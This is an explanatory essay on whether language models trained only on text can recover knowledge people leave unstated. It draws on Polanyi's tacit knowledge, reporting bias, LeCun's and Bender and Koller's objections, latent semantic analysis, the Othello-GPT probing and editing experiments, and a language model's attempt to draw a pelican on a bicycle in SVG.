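# Can language models learn from text what people never state? Tacit knowledge, explicit shortcuts and the evidence from drawing in code

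## What people know but do not say, and what a text corpus contains

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a piece of text continues. It learns from a corpus, a very large collection of text written by people, who leave out most of what they know. Hardly anyone writes down that a bicycle's two wheels stand on the same ground, or that the saddle is higher than the pedals. Some researchers think a program that learns only from text can work out a good deal that writers never stated. Others think it succeeds only where a document in the corpus spells out the answer, or that knowledge of this kind never gets into text at all.

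Drawing offers a concrete case of this disagreement, because a model that has never processed an image can still produce a picture in a format that describes pictures as text. To write code that draws a bicycle, the model has to supply a position and a size for every part. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) tried a slightly harder version, a pelican riding a bicycle, on Olmo 3, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page lists Olmo as a text model whose makers have released its training data. Olmo spent nearly fifteen minutes generating working notes and then a short drawing file, with comments such as "Bike frame", "Left wing" and "Feet on pedals". The picture consists of two circles, a brown box and some triangles, and Willison could recognise neither a pelican nor a bicycle in it. He notes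 that models of this size (32 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters) generally do badly at the task. The result therefore doesn't show what the strongest models can do, but it does show that a model can name the parts of a drawing mostly correctly and still put most of them in the wrong place.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is what a person knows or can do without stating it, either because it is hard to put into words or because nobody needs to say it. The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher. He developed the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by saying that we can know more than we can tell.

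Polanyi's standard example is cycling. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he points out that a cyclist can ride with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. She attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular acts that she could not list. Polanyi calls her knowledge of those acts tacit, and he finds the same structure in recognising a face. Any description of a friend fits millions of strangers, yet we can pick the friend out at a glance. British police of his day helped witnesses build a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, but the composite was still only one clue among others.

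People do teach cycling partly in words, but Polanyi argues that instruction always leaves a gap, which the pupil closes by intelligent effort. What the pupil discovers in doing so is what the teacher could not tell. A text corpus contains plenty of instruction, but a language model has no body or bicycle with which to close the gap as a human reader does.

Putting a skill into words can also go wrong in a more ordinary way. Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, quotes the rule that Polanyi himself gave for staying upright: steer towards the side you are falling to, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of your speed divided by the angle of imbalance. The physics of a steady turn gives the same relation. Gravity pulls a leaning rider over, the turn pushes her back up, and the two balance when

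r = v² / (g · tan α),

where r is the radius, v the speed, α the angle of lean and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 5 degrees, r comes to about 29 metres. Nobody learns to cycle by working this out, and Polanyi agreed that the rule was of no use to a cyclist.

Gourlay goes further and says that Polanyi got the matter completely wrong. He cites a 1988 study by Doyle, who saw from the marks of wet tyres on a dry surface that the front wheel turns briefly away from a corner before turning into it. Most riders believe they do the opposite. The charge against Polanyi seems too strong, since his rule is about recovering from a wobble, which is a different manoeuvre from starting a turn. The riders' mistaken belief is more interesting here, because it means a corpus can contain thousands of sincere but false accounts by competent riders, alongside a correct formula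 that no rider uses.

In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to a limit on automation. A traditional programmer has to write out every step of a task, and so cannot automate one whose steps nobody can state. Autor used this to explain why computers had taken over so much routine clerical and production work, but not jobs that need judgement, persuasion or manual skill. Machine learning offers a way round this limit, because a program can learn a pattern from examples without anyone stating the rule. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from records of earlier games, which were examples of the skill itself. A text corpus also contains examples of writing and programming, but for cycling it contains only what people say about it.

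### Why things go unsaid

Much of what is missing from text would be easy to say, unlike most of Polanyi's examples, and is missing for other reasons. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how scientists learn to build lasers, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Relational" knowledge is tacit only because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. "Somatic" knowledge depends on the human body and brain, though science could in principle spell it out. "Collective" knowledge belongs to a society, and Collins sees no way, given what anyone knows now, to make it explicit. A single activity usually involves more than one kind. A summary of his book at Chicago Reference treats balancing on a bicycle as somatic and riding it through traffic as partly collective.

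The relational cases matter most for a language model. They involve what we can call unstated facts, which writers could easily state but leave out because readers already know them. For example, if you push a table across a room, the cups on it move too, but almost nobody has a reason to write that outside discussions of common sense. The general tendency to mention the unusual and omit the obvious is called reporting bias, and it makes frequency in text differ from frequency in the world. A novelist will mention that a bicycle has a buckled wheel, but not that it has two wheels. Reporting bias could therefore mislead a program that learns from frequencies in text. Researchers have measured it for colours, actions and much else.

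Many texts together also reflect information that no writer has. Suppose someone counts how often the words "umbrella", "sunburn" and "exam" appear in millions of undated messages. The counts move together in regular ways because the time of year affects what people write about. The season is a latent variable here, a quantity that is never written down but influences which words appear. Such information overlaps with Collins's collective knowledge, but Collins means a competence that a person acquires by living among other people, and he argues that machines, which do not share that life, should not count as having knowledge at all. Whether a program can recover the season from the messages is a narrower question that experiments can answer.

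Not everyone knows how the parts of a bicycle fit together, though it seems like common knowledge that nobody needs to state. In *The Science of Cycology*, the psychologist Rebecca Lawson gave people a partial sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the missing frame, the pedals and the chain. She counted only errors that would seriously impair how the bicycle worked, such as a frame that joined the two wheels and made steering impossible. More than 200 visitors to university open days took the test, and over 96% of them had learnt to cycle as children.

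| Who drew | People | Frame wrong | Pedals wrong | Chain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cyclists | 64 | 13% | 9% | 44% |
| Non-cyclists told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 23% | 11% | 50% |
| Regular cyclists | 65 | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| Non-cyclists with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 2% | 3% | 12% |

Nearly all the chain errors had the chain looping round both wheels. Poor drawing skill does not explain them, because 36% of the first group also picked the wrong chain from four ready-made pictures, and most of the errors disappeared when there was a bicycle in the room. Lawson argues that people do not store the layout because they can nearly always look at a bicycle when they need to. So the typical person who writes about bicycles may not know where the chain goes, and a model that learns the layout from text must either learn it from the minority who do know, such as mechanics,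 or infer it from what chains and pedals do. The figures are also a useful baseline for judging models, since a model that misplaces the chain in a drawing does no worse than many people.

### How a model learns from a corpus, and what is in one

Training begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "The chain runs from the pedals to the rear wheel", a model that gave "wheel" a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of about 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 gets about 4.6. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the average penalty. Grammar, style and facts about chains all matter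 in the same way, by improving the prediction. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained their base models by next-token prediction on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and then on a further 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The version that Willison used was also trained on worked examples and on problems with checkable answers. It is therefore fair to say that most of a model's knowledge comes from next-token prediction, but other training also shapes a finished chatbot.

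*SwaFlow* (2026), which reuses the main Olmo corpus to train a different family of models, lists the corpus's make-up by weight. Web pages make up 76%, scientific PDFs nearly 14%, code about 7%, mathematical web pages under 3%, papers from a preprint server a little under 1%, and Wikipedia 0.04%. The PDFs reach the model as plain text, as Ettinger and colleagues explain, so a diagram in a physics paper does not arrive as a picture.

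Much of such a corpus is not ordinary prose. Web pages include photo captions, short descriptions of images for blind readers, repair guides, assembly instructions and lessons in how to draw a horse starting from two ovals. Code includes programs that lay out screens, plot charts and move figures about in games. Public code collections also contain drawing files, some with a comment naming each shape. A text-only model, meaning one trained on text and code but no images, has therefore still read a vast amount written by people who were looking at pictures. An explicit shortcut is a passage or labelled file in the training data that gives the answer directly, so the model need not infer it. One of the main disputes is how far labelled drawing files act as shortcuts.

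Researchers often use two tools to find out what a model has learned. The older is the static word embedding, a fixed list of numbers for each word, computed from co-occurrence statistics (counts of how often two words appear near each other in a corpus). "Bicycle" and "motorcycle" get similar lists because both appear near "ride" and "helmet". Each word has the same list in every sentence, so "chain" has one list for both bicycle chains and hotel chains. The other tool is the linear probe, a simple regression or classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For example, a researcher can feed a model the names of a thousand cities, fit a weighted sum of the activations to the latitudes of eight hundred, and check whether the same sum predicts the latitudes of the other two hundred.

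### How text becomes a picture

Scalable Vector Graphics, or SVG, is a text format that describes a picture as shapes with coordinates, sizes and colours. Four lines are enough for a smiley face:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100"><circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="gold"/>
<circle cx="35" cy="40" r="5"/><circle cx="65" cy="40" r="5"/>
<path d="M 30 60 Q 50 80 70 60" stroke="black" fill="none"/>
</svg>
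```

The first line sets up a canvas 100 units wide and 100 high and puts a gold disc of radius 40 at its centre. The first number in each position is the distance from the left edge and the second is the distance from the top. The eyes are 40 units from the top, which puts them above the middle of the face. The mouth runs from (30, 60) to (70, 60) and bends towards (50, 80), which pulls its middle down to 70. Changing that 80 to 40 would raise the middle to 50 and make a frown. Later shapes cover earlier ones, so if the gold disc came last, it would hide the eyes and mouth.

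Olmo's attempt gets the wheels right, with two circles of radius 15 centred at (30, 60) and (70, 60), so they are equal in size, level and not touching. The other parts are misplaced. The frame is a brown rectangle whose lower edge is at y = 35, where y increases downward, but the two bars that should hold it up stop short at y = 40. The pelican's body is centred at y = 65, lower than the wheel hubs. The triangles marked "Feet on pedals" hang from the level of the bottom of the wheels, and the file contains no pedals. The model predicted each of these numbers, as one or more tokens, from the text before it. Getting them right requires knowing where things go relative to one another. People seldom write this down, and they use units of a 100-by-100 canvas only when writing a drawing file.

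One view is that text does not contain the knowledge people leave unstated. It would count against this view if a text-only model reliably got right things nobody had written down. A second view is that a model must recover the unstated structure behind text to predict it well enough. This view would be weakened if models kept improving at prediction but still failed on what writers leave out. A third view is that models succeed because their training data contains explicit examples that are hard to spot. This view would be refuted if a model drew just as well after researchers removed those examples and trained it again from scratch.

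## The view that unstated knowledge cannot be learned from text

### An object on a table

The best-known example for the first view comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He used the pushed table already mentioned, with an unspecified object in place of the cups, in episode 258 of the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun believes that even a "GPT 5000" would never learn that the object will move with the table, because "that information is just not present in any text."

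LeCun argues that no text explains what happens to the object. He also assumes, without saying so, that a model can learn from text only what some text explains. If both premises are true, neither a bigger model nor a bigger corpus would help. In the same answer, though, he makes the weaker claim that the amount of information about the world in text is "tiny compared to what we need to know", which implies that text contains some of it. Most of the arguments for this view support either the stronger or the weaker claim much better than the other.

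LeCun thinks babies learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and he wants machines to do the same by predicting what happens next in a video. In a later interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, 2024), he says that prediction can probably produce a model of the world, but that predicting words most probably can't, because language carries too little information.

### How much a child sees

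LeCun supports this with a calculation. He gave the 2024 figures in the second podcast and revised figures to Gamble in 2026, in *AI for the Real World*.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours awake by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Bytes per second from the eyes | 20 million | about 2 million |
| Bytes seen by age four | about 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁴ |
| Bytes of text used to train a model | 2 × 10¹³ | roughly 10¹⁴ |
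| Years a person would need to read it | 170,000 | 400,000 |

In LeCun's 2024 estimate, the child had taken in about 50 times as much data as the language model. His 2026 estimate no longer gives the child more, mainly because he now assumes that the eyes send a tenth as much data as before (one byte per second for each of about a million nerve fibres per eye). His conclusion has not changed. He told Gamble that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI, and he has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build an alternative.

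Lex Fridman, interviewing LeCun in 2024, objected that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may contain far more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun answered that the world is still much richer than anything language can express. But his own research gives a reason to agree with Fridman about the bytes. He argues that a system learning from video should discard whatever it can't predict, such as the texture of a carpet, and much of what a child sees is similarly unpredictable. The total number of bytes also can't show that any particular fact is missing from text, since a fact like "things on a table move with it" takes up only about 30 bytes.

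### The octopus

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue for a more general conclusion. They use "form" for any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning, as they define it, is a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate, usually about the world outside language. A corpus contains only the expressions. They conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn M, and they illustrate this with a story.

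Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict B's replies accurately and notices which words appear in similar contexts. It still couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Eventually it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

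Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It may have noticed that B answered similar messages, about mangoes and nails, with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that A then supplies all the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus fails to help, because it would have to connect words to things and reason about a new situation.

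Bender and Koller don't think that listening for longer would help the octopus, because people always have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This argument works against an octopus that only memorises, but it is less convincing against one that has worked out general rules from the messages, for instance about what people can do with long, stiff objects. The second view holds that good prediction requires working out such rules.

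Bender and Koller also imagine a model that has read all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub but has never seen a program run. They say it could not learn what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes unit tests, which are short checks that specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This concession matters for drawing because real corpora are full of similar material. For example, the comment "left wing" above a triangle in a drawing file links the words to a position and a shape, even if it doesn't link them to a bird.

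Their paper makes two claims. The first, that form alone doesn't supply meaning, is nearly true by their definition of meaning. The second is a prediction about behaviour, that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Only the second bears on whether a model can put the pedals in the right place, since a model could do that without knowing, in their sense, what a pedal is.

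The evidence Bender and Koller gave for the prediction now looks weak. They gave the bear emergency as a prompt to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and one of its five answers was to strap the sticks to your chest and run away. When asked to complete "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. Bender and Koller argued that no pure language model could do this sum. Later in 2020, the blogger Gwern Branwen tried their prompts on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog post from that year, GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about bears. The post defends Bender and Koller on the bear example because they meant it as an illustration, and because roughly recalling official safety advice is not the same as inventing a weapon. That seems fair, but it doesn't answer the evidence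 against their claim about arithmetic.

### Skills that are not sentences

Philosophers and sociologists make a separate argument, based on what people can do with their bodies. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, held that an expert's skill does not consist of rules or statements at all. Collins's somatic knowledge is a related idea. If a skill is not a set of sentences, then a corpus lacks it because no sentence could contain it, whereas a sentence could have mentioned the cups on the table.

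In *AI and the limits of language* (Noema, 2022), LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning apply this to language models. They argue that every way of representing something compresses it, and that each loses something different. In their view, language describes discrete objects, their properties and their relations well, but describes irregular shapes, motion, complicated mechanisms and the movements needed to surf a wave badly. They point out that IKEA's assembly instructions use only drawings, and that reading a score, hearing the music and being able to play it are all different. They grant that a language model is skilled at continuing a text plausibly, but a model of that time could explain long division without being able to do it. They conclude that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if the training lasted until the heat death of the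 universe. A 2023 piece in The Hedgehog Review draws a similar conclusion about tacit and embodied ways of knowing, for language models of any size.

This argument is hard to fault when it concerns performing a physical skill, since no amount of reading gives a program a sense of balance. It applies much less directly to drawing in code, which requires only suitable numbers, not a hand or eye. Browning and LeCun say language expresses relations between discrete objects well, and the position of a saddle relative to the pedals is such a relation. The curve of a pelican's neck is an irregular shape, so on their account it should be harder to express.

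### Unstated does not mean untraceable

Suppose LeCun is right that nobody has ever written down what happens to the object on the table. It doesn't follow that text contains no information about it. Let X be the fact that things on a table move with it, and let T be everything that people have written. Then T carries information about X whenever

P(T | X) ≠ P(T | not X),

in other words, whenever people would probably have written something different if X were false. They surely would have. In a world where objects stayed behind when the surface under them moved, no waiter in any novel would carry drinks on a tray, and nobody would complain about spilling coffee on a train. None of these passages states X, but all of them fit it better than its opposite.

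Weak evidence can add up. A passage that is just 1% more likely to be written if X is true than if it is false is almost no evidence for X on its own. A thousand such passages, if independent, favour X by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000 to 1. Real passages are not independent, because writers copy one another, and a language model may not combine them this way. The calculation shows only that the second premise of LeCun's argument is false as a general rule.

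The claim that text lacks some piece of knowledge is also hard to test. Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, points out that a researcher can examine a text-only model only by putting a task into words and reading its reply. A task that can be put into words could in principle be learned from text, and nobody can check whether the model has knowledge that can't be put into words. Trott, who studies language and cognition, had expected that reasoning about a rock hitting a vase would require experience of rocks and vases, and the success of text-only models surprised him. He adds that a model may reach the right answer quite differently from a person, even by looking it up.

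### How models came to answer such questions

Current chatbots answer LeCun's table question correctly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because his first premise was doubtful from the start. Mechanics textbooks cover the same situation, usually with a crate on a truck. Friction carries the crate along as long as the truck's acceleration stays below μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the two surfaces and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Since 2022, the transcript of LeCun's interview has also given the answer in plain words.

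A better-documented case concerns similar questions that GPT-2 had failed, from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* put the same questions, word for word, to a newer version of GPT-3, which answered them. The post also tried a reworded variant of each, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's own examples by hand, and found no sign that it had. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that some specific examples had been fixed but the general problems, including those with physical and social reasoning, had not.

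Both could be right. Success on a list of examples doesn't prove a general ability, so it doesn't refute Marcus's complaint. LeCun's claim is easier to refute, because he said no text-trained model would ever learn one particular fact, and a single model that learned it from text would prove him wrong. But a correct answer doesn't show how the model got it. On the second view, the model worked it out from text about trays and trains. On the third, it had read about the crate, or a page of common-sense questions. A chatbot may also have learned it in later training, which often includes images. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to test a text-only model on situations that nobody has described.

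In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun now makes a prediction about such situations. He says that developers tune models on common questions, but that there is always a "long tail" of others on which a model that seemed brilliant suddenly gives nonsensical answers. This claim about which questions models fail is much easier to test than a claim about what is missing from all the text in the world.

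### Absent, thin, biased or costly

The strong claim, that the information is absent, therefore holds at most for things that would leave no trace in what people write. The weaker claim has several versions. If the evidence in text is merely thin, more text will help, as in the calculation above. If it is biased, more text of the same kind could make a model more confident of the wrong answer. *To Dissect an Octopus* gives the example of "pigs fly", which may well appear more often than "pigs walk". The post suggests that a model might overcome this bias by learning what writers tend to leave out and storing the facts accordingly. Experiments on colour and the other senses test whether models do this.

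The evidence could also be in the text but take too many resources to extract. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, argues that the form of language leaves much of its meaning unspecified, and that limits on resources may stop larger models from approaching understanding. Cheaper computing or better training methods could overturn the claim about resources.

LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he told Gamble that language models work well because manipulating symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning". Drawing in SVG only partly fits this exception. The file is code, and a model can learn from other files how to write a valid circle. But the rules of SVG don't determine where a bicycle's chain goes, so the model also needs the sort of physical knowledge that LeCun says text can't supply.

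## The view that predicting text requires recovering what produced it

LeCun and his opponents agree that a program can learn how the world works by predicting what comes next. They disagree about whether text is enough; LeCun thinks the program needs something like video. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the training of language models with predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain builds a model of its surroundings by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when a prediction is wrong. On this comparison, predicting the next word is only the task, and what a language model learns in order to do it could be much richer.

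### Why prediction might require a model of the world

On this view, what people write results from how things are, what they have seen and what they want. These causes are far more orderly than the sentences they produce, so a program that captures the order needs fewer rules than one that stores the sentences. A model can't store all its training text (Olmo 3 was trained on well over a hundred tokens per parameter), so training tends to favour the more compact program.

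Suppose the texts in a corpus compare the heights of 20 bicycle parts, two at a time. For example, the saddle is above the pedals, and the bell is above the front hub. There are 190 possible pairs. A program could store each comparison separately, or it could store one height per part and work out all 190 comparisons from those 20 numbers, including any that no writer made. Storing the heights takes less space and gives better predictions on new text.

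Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, told Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA that when a network compresses the statistics of text very well, it learns a representation of the process that produced the text, because text is "a projection of the world" (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it.

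Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, used the idea in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) to argue that predicting text can require more ability than humans have. He credits Sutskever with the thought that a predictor must learn "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". Many of these processes aren't human. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how the experiment turned out, so a program that knew everything about how scientists write would still predict it badly.

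The training penalty shows why the task has no ceiling at human level. If P is the true distribution of the next token and Q is the model's, the average penalty is

H(P) + D(P‖Q).

H(P) is the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor. D(P‖Q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. Any mismatch therefore increases the model's loss, even one that no human could detect.

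But penalizing a model for predicting text badly doesn't guarantee that it will learn what produced the text. One of Yudkowsky's own examples is a list on the internet of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Training would reward a model for learning to factor the numbers, but he accepts that a GPT obviously won't learn to do this when the primes are large. Commenters on his post similarly argued that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to what a particular system, with its own limits, will achieve. So the argument needs evidence that actual models recover the structure behind the text they predict.

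### What an encyclopedia teaches about words it doesn't contain

Some of this evidence predates modern language models. *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (Landauer and Dumais, 1997) tries to explain how children learn so many words from reading. A typical American seventh grader learns 10 to 15 new words a day, mostly this way. Yet when researchers tested children before and after they read a text, the children had learned only about one word for every 20 paragraphs, which is 2.5 words a day for a child who reads 50 paragraphs. Landauer and Dumais suspected that the children were also learning about words that were not on the page, because every passage slightly improves a reader's grasp of how the whole vocabulary fits together.

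They tested this with latent semantic analysis. The method starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each passage, with a row for each word and a column for each passage. It shrinks large counts and gives less weight to words spread evenly over many passages. It then compresses the table with a standard technique, singular value decomposition, so that a few hundred numbers describe each word instead of one number per passage. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, which is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

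A tiny table shows why compression helps:

| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| gears | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| brakes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| verb | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| noun | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Gears" and "brakes" never appear in the same passage, so their cosine is 0, the same as that of "gears" and "verb". Compressing the three columns to two merges the first two passages, because both contain "car". This links "gears" to "brakes", raising their cosine to 1, while the cosine of "gears" and "verb" stays at 0.

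Landauer and Dumais applied latent semantic analysis to 30,473 articles from an encyclopedia for young students, about 4.6 million words, and kept 300 numbers per word. They then gave it 80 questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, each asking which of four words is closest in meaning to another. It got 64.4% right, while applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. After a correction for guessing, it scored about 53% with compression and only 16% without. They chose 300 partly because it did best on this test among the many sizes they tried, but a fairly broad range of sizes around it did nearly as well.

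To find out how much of this came from passages without the tested word, they replaced the word with a nonsense word in a chosen number of passages, so that they controlled how often the method met it. They also varied how much other text the method read. The results fitted the formula

z = a · log(bT) · log(cS),

where z measures how clearly the right answer stands out from the wrong ones, T is the total number of passages, S is the number that contain the word, and a, b and c are constants. Because the two logarithms multiply, other reading makes each encounter with a word more useful. Landauer and Dumais used the formula to simulate a seventh grader who had already read 25,000 passages. One more paragraph added about 0.05 words to her vocabulary through the words it contained and 0.15 through all the words it didn't. That makes three quarters of the total indirect, and 50 paragraphs a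 day yield about 10 words, which is close to what children actually learn.

The three-quarters figure is an extrapolation from 80 test words to the whole of English, so it is less certain than the test score. Latent semantic analysis also learns only which words are similar. It ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". It can learn that gears and brakes are related, but not where either is on a bicycle.

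### Othello from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked in *Emergent World Representations* whether a predictor can recover something more structured, the position in a game of Othello. The game starts with four discs in the centre of an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board, which keep changing.

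The researchers trained a small GPT model, now known as Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers did not tell the model that the tokens stood for squares, that B4 was next to C4, or that the game had a board, two colours and rules. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves. On games it had never seen, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on far fewer games, played by tournament players, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

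Memorization can't explain this, because the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with a disc on C5, and its error rate was still just 0.02%. Some positions from those games also come up through other sequences of moves, but the model is given only the sequences.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square of the board was empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates above 20% in every layer. Probes with one extra layer of calculation got the error down to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained model never got below 25%. So the trained model's activations contained information about the board, although the model might not have been using it.

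The test of whether it was using it was to change the board. The researchers chose one disc, say a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as black. Each small step followed

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x,

where x is the list of activations, L is the mismatch between the probe's reading and the desired board, and α is the step size. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because the model's calculations otherwise partly restored the original disc. They didn't touch the list of moves. The model's predictions nevertheless shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, including boards that didn't match the moves it had read. This is much better evidence than the probes alone, since it shows that the predictions depend on the board.

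### Later checks

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify the wrong property. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white, and the error fell below 10%. The model predicts moves for both players, so it can use the same rule on every turn if it represents the board from the current player's point of view. A linear probe can't recover black and white from that representation, because it would have to combine "mine" and "yours" with whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't do that. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later work has found a linear representation of the board even in models with a single layer, though it is weaker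 than in deeper models.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The table gives the range of error rates for versions trained from scratch on random games.

| Training games | Illegal when predicting one move | Illegal when predicting two moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 36–74% | 71–88% |
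| 20,000 | 24–38% | 63–77% |
| 200,000 | 14–21% | 44–49% |
| 2 million | 8–16% | 26–36% |
| Full set | under 0.1% | 3–6% |

All seven models learned to make legal moves, but they needed a lot of data for a game with such short rules. After training on 2 million games, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime, they still got roughly one prediction in ten wrong. Models already trained on ordinary text generally did no better, and often did worse.

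Yuan and Søgaard also checked whether different models had learned the same thing. They looked for a single linear transformation that would turn one model's activations into another's, and in some cases they matched up to 99% of the activations without any paired examples. They call this considerably stronger evidence for an internal board than probes provide, and a counterexample to Bender and Koller. The result shows that the models share a structure, but that structure could be only partly a board, so Li and colleagues' editing experiment still seems the better evidence.

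In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues extend the idea of shared structure beyond games. They argue that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text, because all the data come from the same world. If so, a good text-only model should have much of the structure that a vision model has. But networks of similar design might also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the world. And two networks can both represent a pelican as more like a heron than a bus while representing the shape of its beak differently.

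### Why a board game is easier than the world

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello as a deterministic process in which each sequence of moves produces exactly one board. The move list contains everything needed to work out the board, whereas a corpus about bicycles omits nearly everything about them and includes some false claims, such as riders' accounts of how they turn a corner. The random games also have no reporting bias, because the program that generated them recorded every move.

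Training on Othello also exposes mistakes quickly. A model that has the colour of one disc wrong will soon give a high probability to an illegal move, and it gets such feedback up to 60 times a game. A model that has a bicycle chain in the wrong place can train on thousands of pages about cycling holidays without that error increasing its loss. Researchers can also check Othello-GPT against the true board on every move. They have decoded rough maps, among other things, from general language models, but there they can check only the few properties they think to look for. Othello-GPT shows that next-token prediction can produce an internal model of something the training data never describes, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens with ordinary text.

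### Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense

The editing experiment also matters to Budding's (2025) argument, in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies's definition requires more than behaviour that fits a rule, but the rule need not be written out as it would be in a database. In Budding's example, a network that tells cats from dogs might give answers that fit both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, and the answers alone don't show which one it uses.

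Davies sets three conditions, which Budding illustrates with questions about tourist attractions. "Semantic description" requires inputs and outputs to stand for something, as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" do. "Causal systematicity" requires all answers involving the same fact to have a common internal cause, so that every answer about where the Eiffel Tower is depends on the same component, not on a separately memorised reply. "Syntactic structure" requires the questions about that fact to share an internal feature that leads them to that component.

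Davies thought that neural networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. The word "coffee" produces one pattern of activation in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no identical feature. Budding replies that the patterns need only be close together, as they are in language models, because these models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers. A defender of Davies could object that closeness is a matter of degree and doesn't guarantee a common cause.

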